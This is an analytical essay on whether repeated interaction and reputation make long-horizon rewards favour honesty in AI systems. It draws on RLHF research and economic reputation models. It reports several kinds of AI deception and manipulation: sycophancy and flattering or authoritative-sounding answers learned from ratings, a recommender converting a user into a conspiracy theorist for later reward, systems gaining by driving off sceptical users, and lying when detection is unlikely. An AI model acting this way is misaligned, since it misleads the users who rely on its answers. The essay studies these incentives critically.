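# Whether repeated interaction and reputation make long-horizon rewards favor AI honesty

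## The argument that longer horizons reward honesty

Many AI systems learn from people's responses. Recommender systems learn from clicks, and chatbots learn partly from people's judgments of their answers. Such a system can gain from *deception*, which here means causing someone to hold a false belief because it benefits the deceiver, whether by lying, omission or selective truth. This definition doesn't require conscious intent. A common reply to this worry is that users who discover a deception may stop trusting the system or leave, so a system whose reward depends on months of use should do better by being honest. Economists have long made the same argument about merchants, and have also shown where it can fail.

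### How a reward becomes behavior

In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives a numerical score, the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. After enough rounds, the system behaves as though it were seeking the reward, whether or not anything inside it represents that aim.

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging AI companies to offer a mode that serves users' long-term well-being, describes the basic process. Raters compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and training makes similar responses more likely. Developers often train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then use it to score far more answers than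 people could read.

A rating measures what the rater believes about an answer. When the rater can check the answer, for instance by running a piece of code, that belief is usually accurate. But if a user asks whether a contract clause protects them and can't check the answer, a confident wrong answer may earn the same rating as a confident right one, and a better rating than an honest statement that the clause is unclear. Training then reinforces the confidence along with any knowledge behind it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that, without special measures, RLHF in general may push a model to win over its raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

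The most familiar result is *sycophancy*, agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant. According to Anderson and colleagues, raters reward affirmation, and the model learns to treat comforting people and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing. Something similar happens outside chat. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a study of language models that trade in online marketplaces, reviews earlier experiments and reports that they repeatedly found that models behave worse once honesty no longer brings the highest payoff.

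How much of this survives a longer view depends on the *reward horizon*, meaning how far into the future the consequences counted in the reward extend. A developer can set it with a hard stop, such as the end of a conversation, or with a *discount factor*, a number d between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every period it lies in the future. The system then maximizes

r₀ + d·r₁ + d²·r₂ + d³·r₃ + …

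where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one period later. With d = 0.98 a week, a reward one year away counts for about 35 percent of its face value, and a steady reward of 1 every week, forever, is worth 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 today. With d = 0 only the present counts, and researchers call such a system *myopic*.

### The case for long horizons

Adam Smith gave an early version of the argument in his lectures on jurisprudence (AdamSmithWorks, *Part II*). He reasoned that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by appearing to cheat than he could gain by cheating a neighbor. People who seldom deal with one another are readier to cheat, because they can gain more from a smart trick than they lose from the damage to their reputation. Smith applied the same reasoning to nations, which negotiate with one another only two or three times a century. France, he said, had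 had a bad reputation since Louis XIV, but this had not harmed its interests at all.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modeled firms that sell goods whose quality buyers cannot fully judge before purchase. No court enforces the firms' promises, and the managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Such a firm delivers what it promised only if the discounted profits it would lose on future sales exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

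The argument holds that if an AI system's reward covers months of use, users have time to discover its false answers, as when its code fails in production or a doctor contradicts its reassuring diagnosis. Some users trace the failure to the system and rely on it less, or cancel. A flattering answer slightly raises one rating, whereas a departure removes every reward that user would have supplied afterwards. A longer horizon increases the loss from a departure but not the gain from a single lie. A system that gives enough weight to future reward should therefore forgo any one-off gain that carries even a small risk of losing the user. Nobody has to build the system to value honesty or recognize each lie at the time, because later departures lower the reward anyway.

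The argument is stronger for a model that talks with many people, because a tendency to deceive can affect thousands of conversations. If each conversation carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that the user catches the deception, the chance that at least one of 10,000 users catches it is above 99.99 percent. That user can publish the transcript, and people whom the system never deceived can then trust it less. A single discovery can therefore damage the system's *reputation*, which is what others currently believe about its honesty or ability based on its record.

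There is also a precedent in industry. Clickbait raises immediate clicks but erodes viewers' later trust in the recommendations. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommender partly to avoid clickbait.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. Claude interacts with so many people, Anthropic writes, that it is in an "unusually repeated game", where a dishonest act that looks ethical in the case at hand can severely compromise trust in Claude afterwards. In a *repeated game*, the same parties meet again and can base their actions on what happened before. This reasoning helps to support a strict standard, under which Claude should not tell even a white lie such as claiming to love a gift it dislikes. Elsewhere, Anthropic suggests that Claude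 imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, since its choices about how to respond are more like policies than individual decisions.

The passage is narrower than the general argument, though. It gives the model a reason to be honest, alongside others such as ordinary ethics and the health of public debate, but it does not predict that users' reactions alone would train a model to be honest. Anthropic does not rely on those reactions alone. It writes on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. To the extent that this works, the model learns to be honest without users having to catch it lying.

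### The opposite worry

A longer horizon also gives a system more time and more incentive to change the people who rate it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary user, Bob, and a system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure, which earns a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at +100. The total reward is negative after one step but positive from the third step on, so over a horizon that long, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as he has them will convert him. Bob doesn't leave in disgust, because by the time he would decide whether to stay, he approves of what the system shows him.

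They also prove a more general result for a simple class of models, in which a person can be in one of two states of mind and the system can permanently move the person from the original state to the other. If the best long-run average reward per step that the system can earn is higher with the change than without it, by any fixed margin, then influencing the person is optimal for some long enough horizon. The reasoning is similar to the case for honesty, in which a lasting loss outweighs a one-off gain from lying, except that here a lasting gain outweighs a one-off loss from changing the person's state of mind.

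Teaching someone a difficult idea is an honest form of influence, but like manipulation, it takes many steps and changes how the person judges later answers. The training signal in these models does not distinguish teaching from manipulation, since both leave the user more satisfied.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) raises the possibility that a system could benefit when users leave. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The same could hold for honesty. If the reward is the *average* rating among the users who remain, losing the skeptical ones raises it. Losing users penalizes a system only if the reward is a total that falls when they leave.

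Krueger and colleagues also show that the horizon specified for a learner may differ from the one that shapes its behavior. They gave a learner a discount factor of zero and a choice between two actions, one of which added half a point now and took away a full point at the next step. A myopic learner should always take the half point, and ordinary training produced learners that did. They then trained many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth. This selection step introduced a longer horizon without changing the reward, and the learners often gave up the half point to avoid the later loss.

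In a toy news recommender, the same selection step made predictions more accurate and also made readers' interests and the mix of readers shift faster. Those shifts were built into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real readers change. But it suggests one way long horizons could enter chat products unnoticed. A company that trains on single replies, but chooses which version to release by how many users return, is selecting in a similar way.

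Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two sides by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained over five steps cannot learn a plan that takes ten. It gives slow influence time to produce a net gain in reward. It also lets the reward reflect the long-term harm of some influence, such as clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. Which effect dominates depends on whether the harm ever lowers the reward.

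### Four things that can have a horizon

In a chat product, "long-term" can refer to at least four things: the single reply, the whole conversation, the relationship with one user, and the company's standing with all users. An immediate rating covers the reply. A reward for the conversation might depend on whether the user finished the task. Companies track the relationship through *retention*, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. The company's standing also depends on people who have never used the product but read about its failures in the news.

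Training may reward one of these while the business cares about another. Anderson and colleagues point out that the preference labels in RLHF come from single sessions because such labels are cheap to collect and easy to optimize. The business sets retention targets, but they argue that these don't fix the problem, since they favor continued interaction even when the user would be better off with less. Retention also differs from *engagement*, which measures a user's immediate actions, such as clicks, replies or time spent, although a product can raise both by the same means.

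It is also technically hard to connect the reward to the relationship. Suppose a user cancels in the sixth month, after 300 conversations. Training has to spread that single piece of information over thousands of replies, most of which had nothing to do with the cancellation. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. Anderson and colleagues note that as the horizon grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful, usually immediate approval.

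The repeated game in Claude's constitution is mostly about Anthropic's reputation, because it concerns people's trust in Claude generally. Anthropic has good reason to care about that trust, but it affects a model's training only if someone builds it into the reward or adds it some other way, as Anthropic tries to do with the constitution.

### When deception stops paying

A simple inequality puts the pieces together. Deceiving a user does not pay if

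g < q × e × d^T × V

Here g is the gain from the deception compared with an honest answer, and q is the chance of *detection*, the user's discovery that this particular statement or influence was deceptive. e is the chance that a user who detects the deception leaves. d is the discount factor per period, and T is the number of periods before the discovery. V is the value of the relationship from the discovery on, measured in reward. If users stay but rely on the system less, e can instead stand for the share of V that is lost.

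If d = 0.98 a week, V = 50 and g = 0.5, the whole relationship is worth a reward of 1 every week forever, and the lie gains half a week's reward.

| | Lie that the user catches at once | Harm that comes to light after 52 weeks | Reward that stops when the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection, q | 0.2 | 0.02 | any |
| Chance of leaving, e | 0.5 | 0.25 | any |
| Discount for delay, d^T | 1 | 0.35 | any |
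| Value that the reward counts, V | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Expected cost | 5 | about 0.09 | 0 |
| Gain, g | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better policy | honesty | deception | deception |

When a lie comes out at once, the expected loss is ten times the gain, and honesty would still be the better choice if users caught only 3 percent of such lies. When the harm is delayed, the expected loss is about one fifty-seventh as large. Most of that drop comes from the lower chance of detection, and discounting accounts for less than a factor of three. Without discounting, the expected loss would be 0.25, still only half the gain.

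A higher discount factor can reverse the result in the delayed case. If d rises to 0.995 and the user still supplies a reward of 1 a week, V rises to 200 and the expected loss to about 0.77, so honesty earns more reward. The long-horizon argument is correct here, but it requires q and e to be above zero. If no user ever connects the harm with the system, the right-hand side is zero at every discount factor.

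The argument also assumes that the gain from deception comes only once. If the deception instead makes the user slightly easier to please in every later week, as with Bob, the gain recurs every week and grows with patience just as V does. In the delayed case q × e is 0.005, so a lasting gain of just over 0.5% of the weekly reward is enough to make deception more rewarding than honesty, however patient the system is.

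The merchant's version rests on generous assumptions, as Klein and Leffler's model shows. In their market, if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none buys from it again on trust, which amounts to setting q and e to 1 for the whole market. Even then, firms cheat when competition has pushed prices down to cost, because future sales bring no profit and V is zero. Klein and Leffler add that the temptation grows if customers communicate badly or forget, or if new and uninformed ones keep arriving. Their model also prevents a cheat from starting again in the same industry under a new name, which AI agents that trade online may be able to do. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyzes the economics of markets in which such agents lack a persistent identity. It identifies conditions under which reputation alone is not enough and financial penalties can change the incentives.

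The remaining sections examine each factor in turn, starting with the game-theoretic conditions on detection and the value of the future. They then consider evidence from markets, media platforms, language models and their users about how large q, e, T and V are in practice, and whether the loss ever reaches the reward that trains the model.

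## Game theory in which repetition sustains honesty

The break-even condition assumed that a user who discovers a deception leaves with some probability. Game theorists instead derive the user's reaction from what each side has to gain. Their models show that repetition can make honesty the better strategy even for a party with no moral objection to lying. They also show how much the other side has to observe for this to work.

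### A trust game with one strike

Suppose an adviser learns each day whether an investment is good, but a client can't tell. The adviser makes a recommendation, which the client follows or ignores. If the client follows honest advice, each gains 1. If the client follows dishonest advice, the adviser gains 1 + g, where g > 0, and the client loses 1. If the client ignores the advice, both get 0.

If an adviser and a client play only once, the adviser does better by lying when the client follows the advice, so a client who foresees this ignores it. Playing a fixed number of rounds doesn't help either. Nothing comes after the last round, so the adviser would lie in it and the client would ignore the advice, whatever happened earlier. The adviser therefore has no reason to be honest in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

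The result changes if neither side knows when the relationship will end. Suppose the client follows the advice until discovering a lie, then ignores all later advice, a rule called a *grim trigger*. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rounds after today are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 to an honest adviser. An adviser who lies gains g but loses 9, so the adviser tells the truth as long as g is below 9, and the client can safely follow the advice. This is an *equilibrium* because neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. The discount factor can reflect impatience, a one-in-ten chance that the relationship ends after each round, or both.

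Neither side has to act against its own interest for the client to carry out the threat, even though the client also loses by ending a useful relationship. After the lie, the client expects more lies, so its best response is to ignore the advice. The adviser expects to be ignored, so it no longer gains anything from honesty, and each side's expectation makes the other's correct.

Both sides would be better off, though, if they agreed to start again. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) examine which equilibria remain when the two sides can do this. In their model, an adviser and a decision-maker face a new problem every round, disagree at least sometimes about the best action, and see each other's full strategy afterwards. Kivinen and Kuzmics exclude any equilibrium in which, at some point, both sides would prefer to switch to what that equilibrium prescribes at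 another point. No remaining equilibrium gives the decision-maker anything close to the best possible outcome, which is to receive the whole truth and use it entirely for their own benefit.

A decision-maker who already has that outcome can't punish the adviser without giving some of it up, so punishment hurts both sides and both want to drop it. For the threat to be credible, the decision-maker has to make concessions in normal times and withdraw them after a lie. They might sometimes choose the action the adviser prefers, or accept the adviser's exaggerations and act as if they believed them. For example, a customer who wants a trusting relationship with a seller may have to pay a premium or occasionally buy something that isn't quite right for them.

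Someone who has caught a chatbot in a falsehood but still finds it useful has a similar reason to give it another chance. The more useful it is, the less believable it is that one lie would drive the user away.

### When honest mistakes look like lies

*Monitoring* means what the deceived party can observe about the other's conduct, and how reliably. So far the client has learned after every round whether the adviser lied. In practice, honest advisers are sometimes wrong, and the client may see only that the advice turned out badly.

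Suppose 5 percent of honest recommendations fail, every lie fails, and the client can't tell the two kinds of failure apart. Under the one-strike rule, an honest adviser loses the client after 20 rounds on average. Counting the current round, the relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9, instead of 10. The rule punishes honest advisers. It also deters lies less well, because the adviser has less to lose.

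The client could instead forgive the first failure and leave after the second. This restores most of the relationship's value but leaves little penalty for the first lie.

| | No honest mistakes, client leaves after one failure | 5% honest mistakes, client leaves after one failure | 5% honest mistakes, client leaves after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the relationship to an honest adviser | 10 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
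| Largest gain from a first lie that the rule deters | 9 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

More sophisticated rules may do better, but they don't always remove the loss. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) illustrate this with a small game in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. A long-lived player meets a series of users, each of whom plays once. The player earns 2 from honesty toward a user who trusts it, 3 from deceiving such a user, and 1 from deceiving a user who doesn't trust it. Later users never see what the player did, only a public signal that is good with probability p after honesty and with a lower probability q after deception.

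If users could see the player's conduct, a patient player could earn 2 a round. Cripps and colleagues show that if users see only the signal, the most the player can earn in any equilibrium is 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), where p is the probability that honesty produces a good signal and q is the probability that deception does. If p is 90 percent and q is 50 percent, that maximum is 1.75. If p is only 80 percent, it is about 1.33. As p falls toward 75 percent, the maximum falls toward 1, which the player can earn without any trust. So repetition may do little for an honest party whose mistakes are common enough.

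### Building a reputation

In reputation models, users are also unsure what kind of party they are dealing with. The first such models concerned a chain store that wants to look tough, but the same reasoning applies to an adviser who wants to look honest.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson model a store that faces potential rivals one after another, each in a different market. The store earns more than 1 if a rival stays out. If a rival enters, the store can fight and lose 1, or share the market and earn 0. When the number of rivals is known, the store has no reason to fight in the last market, so it has none in the market before that, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson then add a small probability that the store enjoys fighting. Now even an ordinary store fights early rivals, because sharing a market once would reveal that it is ordinary, and every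 later rival would enter.

Even a very small chance that the store enjoys fighting is enough to deter rivals. Suppose a rival gains 0.5 from entering a market if the store shares it and loses 0.5 if the store fights. The rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. A store that enjoys fighting always fights, so each fight at least doubles the probability that the store is of this type. If rivals start with a probability of one in a thousand, it can double fewer than ten times before reaching certainty. Kreps and Wilson find that rivals stay out when more than ten markets remain.

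A client may be unsure whether an adviser never lies. Suppose the client refuses advice only when they think a lie is at least as likely as the truth. Each time refused advice proves true, the client's probability that the adviser never lies at least doubles. A few rounds of truthful advice can then win a suspicious client's lasting trust, provided the client finds out whether the advice they refused was true.

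Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result when rivals merely suspect that the store follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. They also find that a reputation is worth more when more markets remain or the discount factor is higher. This supports the argument that long horizons favor honesty, but only where a reputation for honesty is the profitable one. In their model, the valuable reputation is for driving out competitors, and a more patient firm is more willing to sacrifice profit for it.

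Levine and Fudenberg (1989) generalized the result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. A long-lived player has a single action that it would most like to promise to take every time. If the people it meets give any positive probability to its being someone who always takes that action, then a patient enough player earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would with a binding promise. It can do this by taking the action every time. Whenever people doubt that it will take the action and it does, they become more confident that it always will, so they can doubt it only a limited number of times. Over a long enough future, those early rounds hardly affect its average payoff.

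*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), by the same two economists, extends the bound to conduct that people observe imperfectly. The bound still holds if people can use the outcomes to distinguish the player's possible strategies statistically. In the game with the 90 and 50 percent signals, a small chance that the player is always honest raises a very patient player's guaranteed payoff from at most 1.75 to nearly 2.

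However, this guarantee covers only the player's payoff, not how the player behaves. An opportunist can secure that payoff by acting honestly, but may find a dishonest strategy that yields at least as much.

### When a lie is worth the reputation

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. An adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so a hostile adviser has a reason to behave like a friendly one. Sobel also describes when a hostile adviser benefits from using that credibility to deceive.

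In the one-strike game with a discount factor of 0.9, the future is worth 9 to the adviser, who will therefore tell any lie worth more than 9, even if the client is certain to discover it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lie has to be worth more than 99. A longer horizon raises this threshold, but it remains finite for any discount factor below 1.

Suppose each round carries a 1% chance of an opportunity to tell a lie worth 20, and no other lie is worth telling. At a discount factor of 0.9, the adviser takes the first such opportunity, after 99 honest rounds on average. A client who checked every recommendation until then would find no warning of the lie. Credibility can also increase the gain from lying, because people may bring larger decisions to an adviser who has been right about small ones.

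### Reputations that fade

In Cripps and colleagues' model, one long-lived player meets a sequence of short-lived players, who suspect it may be committed to some action, such as honesty. They see only noisy signals of what it does. Any signal can follow any action, but enough signals would reveal a fixed pattern of conduct. The main result is that if the player isn't committed and would do better in a single round by deviating from that action, then in every equilibrium the short-lived players eventually learn, with probability one, that it isn't committed.

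A player with a strong reputation for honesty loses almost nothing by lying once, because people who are nearly sure it is honest attribute one bad signal to chance. The player therefore lies from time to time, and people gradually learn from the accumulated signals that it is not reliably honest. This need not happen when people observe its conduct perfectly, because the first lie exposes it and can end their trust.

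This is consistent with the guarantee for patient players because the two results answer different questions. Levine and Fudenberg fix people's initial doubt and make the player increasingly patient, so the profitable early years make up most of the total payoff. Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and ask what happens as time passes. A player can therefore earn almost everything that an honest reputation is worth and still end up without one, which is bad for the people who arrive late. Under further conditions, the reputation also disappears when the other side is a single long-lived party rather than a stream of newcomers.

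Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing people's uncertainty about a player, such as the possibility that the player's character will change. People then keep paying attention to new evidence, and recent conduct continues to matter.

### When partial honesty pays better

A party that always keeps its word may still fail to earn trust. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a firm that privately learns its costs and then announces what quality it will supply. An honest firm chooses its announcements strategically but always keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm can break it. Customers see the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past.

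In their example, a firm that supplies high quality to a trusting customer earns 1 when costs are low and loses 1 when they are high. If costs are low 60 percent of the time, a firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality may earn only 0.2 a period on average. If customers believe its announcements, the firm can instead promise high quality only when costs are low and earn an average of 0.6. Honesty has this advantage over a fixed habit because an honest firm can adapt to circumstances and tell customers what to expect.

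But in another equilibrium, even an honest firm earns 0. Customers believe that a firm promising high quality is probably lying, so honest firms avoid making that promise, and customers never learn otherwise. Fudenberg and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do rules out this equilibrium. Suppose the firm can supply only high quality in 1 percent of periods and only low quality in another 1 percent. Honest firms must then make each announcement occasionally, so a promise of high quality can no longer be strong evidence of dishonesty. Keeping the promise builds trust, and a patient firm of either type earns at least about 0.57 in every equilibrium.

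These firms want customers to believe everything they announce. In other models, the best strategy is to be honest just often enough to be trusted. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2019) assumes that every seller can save money by putting in low effort after a buyer trusts them, and that sellers differ only in how much they save. Each buyer sees the outcomes of all past sales and trusts the seller if the probability of high effort is above some threshold.

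If buyers require at least a 75 percent chance of high effort, a seller who always puts in high effort earns more trust than they need. In the equilibria that give a patient seller the highest payoff, every type of seller's behavior depends on the past. Sellers build up a reputation, give up some of it by shirking, and then rebuild it. In the long run, those whose temptation is neither the lowest nor the highest put in high effort three times as often as low effort. If they shirked more, they would lose buyers' trust, and if they shirked less, they would earn less profit. Sellers with stronger temptations can be mistaken for those with weaker ones because every type shirks sometimes.

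Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) find something similar for public announcements in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*. In one example, a health agency monitors an infectious disease. The public wants to take costly precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency wants precautions every time. If the risk is high 30 percent of the time, an honest agency gets precautions 30 percent of the time. The agency would do best if it could commit to warning whenever the risk is high and in about 43 percent of the remaining periods. The public would then hear warnings 60 percent of the time, and half of them would be true, which is just enough to make the public willing to act on them.

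The agency can't commit to this, but the public thinks it may be a type that issues false warnings at some fixed, lower rate. Everyone learns after each period whether the warning was true, yet a false one doesn't prove that the agency is an opportunist, because the other type issues them too. In the agency's best equilibrium, it often chooses randomly between telling the truth, which builds its reputation, and lying, which reduces it. An agency with a very high reputation has little to gain from more, so it always lies when the risk is low, and the public still believes it.

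Mathevet and colleagues show that, under one further assumption about how lying increases with reputation, a patient enough agency behaves for a long initial stretch almost as if it had committed to the best rate of false warnings. Greater patience doesn't make the agency fully honest, because a long horizon rewards only enough honesty to keep the public listening.

### Checks and missing records

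The public in that model learns the truth without effort, but checking an AI system's answer takes time and sometimes expertise. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a receiver who can trust a message or give up some payoff to check it. A lie stays hidden unless the receiver checks. The sender may be someone who never lies, and the receiver may be someone who always checks. Both care about the future, and the relationship ends if the receiver discovers a lie.

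The receiver checks when their belief in the sender's honesty is low and checks less as that belief rises. The sender lies only when they think the receiver is unlikely to be vigilant. At the point where the sender is indifferent between lying and telling the truth,

B = d × c × (V₁ − V₀)

Here B is the gain from a lie, d the discount factor and c the chance of a check. V₁ is the relationship's value to the sender after a check confirms that they told the truth, and V₀ is its value after the receiver trusts without checking. If B = 1, d = 0.9 and V₁ − V₀ = 5, the receiver has to check about 22 percent of messages. A more patient sender needs fewer checks. Lukyanov also finds that a punishment of limited length can deter lying as effectively as ending the relationship, so users don't have to leave forever to deter it.

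If the receiver never checks the sender's claims (c = 0), they learn nothing about the sender's honesty, so repetition can't sustain honesty however patient the sender is. A user might talk to a chatbot for a year and still have almost no evidence about its honesty on questions they never checked.

Evidence can also fail to reach other people. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) models a firm that can erase a bad review, for instance by bribing the customer, for less than it would cost to supply good quality. Consumers see the remaining record but can't tell how many reviews are missing or how old the firm is. An opportunistic firm with a long expected life then earns close to the minimum in every equilibrium, even if such firms are rare.

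Because firms can erase bad reviews, consumers can judge a firm's honesty only by the length of its good record. If honest firms usually last a long time, consumers distrust any firm with a short record, so trust builds very slowly. An opportunist can also easily keep its standing by erasing its latest offense. It still has some incentive to supply good quality, but building a reputation takes so long that the eventual reward adds little to its overall earnings.

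### How an AI service compares

An AI service resembles the long-lived player in these games. One model answers many people, and each contributes little to the developer's revenue or to the training data. Evidence of deception accumulates quickly across all users, but each user sees little of it. If a model deceives users in one in a thousand conversations, and they discover a fifth of those deceptions, a person who has 300 conversations has about a 6 percent chance of discovering at least one.

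The reputation models mostly assume that this evidence is public. In Kreps and Wilson's model, each rival sees every earlier move, and in Mathevet and colleagues' model, everyone learns both the announcement and the truth. Chatbot conversations are usually private, and users rarely tell each other about them. If someone discovers a false answer and tells nobody, the record that the next user sees doesn't change. The effect resembles that of the missing reviews in Pei's model, even if nobody erases anything. Journalists, researchers and people who post transcripts can make some of the evidence public, but mainly for deceptions that are easy to demonstrate.

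Even published errors are hard to interpret, because language models also make honest mistakes. A model may give a false citation because it tends to please the user or because it lacks knowledge, and the transcript may look the same in both cases. Users who leave after one error punish honest models along with deceptive ones, while users who tolerate errors let some deception go unpunished.

Developers also replace their models. With a weekly discount factor of 0.98, a steady reward over all future weeks is worth 49 times one week's reward. If the developer has a 4 percent chance each week of retiring the version, and rewards after retirement count for nothing, the effective discount factor falls to about 0.94 and the future rewards are worth only about 16 times one week's reward. The company keeps its name, so its horizon can be much longer than that of any version it trains.

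Replacing old versions of an AI with new ones might help keep a company honest, because users can't be sure that a new version will behave like the old one and so have a reason to keep watching. But it also lets the company blame a discovered deception on a version it no longer offers. And if a version's reward stops at a known retirement date, it has no future reward to lose by lying just before then, even if its reputation has kept it honest until that point.

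## Game theory in which a good reputation does not require honesty

In the models so far, a party protects its reputation by being honest, because people eventually see evidence of its conduct. Users often get no such evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a family quarrel was their sister's fault may never find out whether the answer was fair, so they judge the chatbot partly by whether the answer sounds right. A chatbot can therefore lose trust by telling an unwelcome truth, but the break-even inequality included only the trust that can be lost by lying.

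### When agreement looks like quality

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, model this problem for news outlets. Some outlets always know the truth and report it. Ordinary outlets have evidence that is right more often than not, and they can report what it shows or the opposite. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart, and an outlet earns more in the future if readers think it is the first kind.

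Suppose readers think A is 80 percent likely to be true and B 20 percent. Half of the outlets are good and always right. The other half are ordinary, with evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. If every outlet reports its evidence honestly, good outlets report A 80 percent of the time, and ordinary ones do so 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 percent of the time. A report of A therefore raises readers' belief that an outlet is good from 50 percent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.56), or 59 percent, while a report of B lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.44), or 31 percent.

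The readers reason correctly, since an outlet that contradicts a claim that is probably true is more likely to have poor information. Their conclusions change completely if they later learn the truth.

| Belief that the outlet is good | Truth stays hidden | Truth turns out to be A | Truth turns out to be B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet reported A | 59% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Outlet reported B | 31% | 0% | 62.5% |

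An ordinary outlet that had no opinion beforehand and sees evidence for B thinks B is 60 percent likely. If readers always learn the truth, their belief in the outlet averages 37.5 percent (0.6 × 62.5) after it reports B and 25 percent after it reports A, so it reports B. If readers never learn the truth, their belief is 31 percent after a report of B and 59 percent after a report of A, so the outlet does better by reporting A. If profits rise in proportion to readers' belief, honest reporting is an equilibrium only when readers learn the truth at least 69 percent of the time.

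Below that level, ordinary outlets slant some of their reports toward A. Readers who expect this give outlets less credit for reporting A, which limits the slant but doesn't remove it. With these numbers, an ordinary outlet suppresses about 23 percent of its evidence for B if the truth comes out half the time, and 43 percent if it comes out a quarter of the time. The share rises toward 55 percent as the chance of the truth coming out approaches zero.

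Patience makes no difference in this model. A report affects only the outlet's future profits, so a higher discount factor multiplies the payoffs from honesty and slanting by the same amount. No one in the model prefers slanted news. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that when good outlets are rare, a rule forcing outlets to report honestly could make the outlets better off without hurting readers.

An outlet can slant the news without inventing facts. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare three reports of a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003. Fox News led with the number of Iraqis that US forces had killed while fending off ambushes. *The New York Times* added that Iraqis disputed the death toll, and Al Jazeera wrote that the only corpses at the city's hospital were civilians'. Their model treats such choices as different reports about what probably happened.

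Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant where outcomes soon become visible, as with weather forecasts, and more where they don't, as in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy. They cite some evidence for this, including a finding that local sports columnists don't excessively favor their home teams when they forecast results. Competition can also help, because a rival's report may expose a slanted one, though it may not if one company owns all the outlets. Before the 2000 US presidential election, television news treated Bush and Gore more equally in more competitive markets, but this is weaker evidence because those markets may differ in other ways.

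Reputation therefore rewards telling people the truth when they later find it out, and agreeing with them when they don't. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code soon learns whether it works. The person who quarreled with their sister has their own account of the quarrel as a prior belief, and may think a chatbot that questions it is less perceptive than one that accepts it.

### Looking expert and looking unbiased

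Advice isn't always honest, even when the truth is certain to come out. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who wants to look well informed and who advises through "cheap talk", meaning messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender. An evaluator always learns the truth afterwards and compares it with the expert's report.

Suppose such experts' evidence is right 70 percent of the time on average, and everyone starts out 90 percent sure of A. If the expert's evidence points to B, A is still 79 percent likely, so the expert is more likely to be right by reporting A. The evaluator never learns that the probability of B has risen from 10 to 21 percent. In this two-outcome case, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the initial probability of A is between 30 and 70 percent.

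Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when the evidence can vary continuously, as with a forecast of next year's sales, fully honest reporting fails to be an equilibrium in almost every version of the model. In their main examples, experts shade their forecasts toward what people already expect, because an extreme forecast would make them look badly informed. Their forecasts still convey some of their information, but not all of it.

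In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory with people in a laboratory. As predicted, reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters were truthful. But the researchers also observed behavior that the standard theory doesn't predict.

An adviser may instead want to look unbiased. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris considers an adviser who wants exactly what the client wants, but whom the client suspects of bias. Suppose a financial adviser thinks a high-fee fund is the client's best choice. Advisers who take secret commissions also recommend that fund, so recommending it would make this adviser look biased. The adviser may then recommend something worse to keep the client's trust for later decisions. If the adviser cares enough about that trust, the client gets no useful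 advice.

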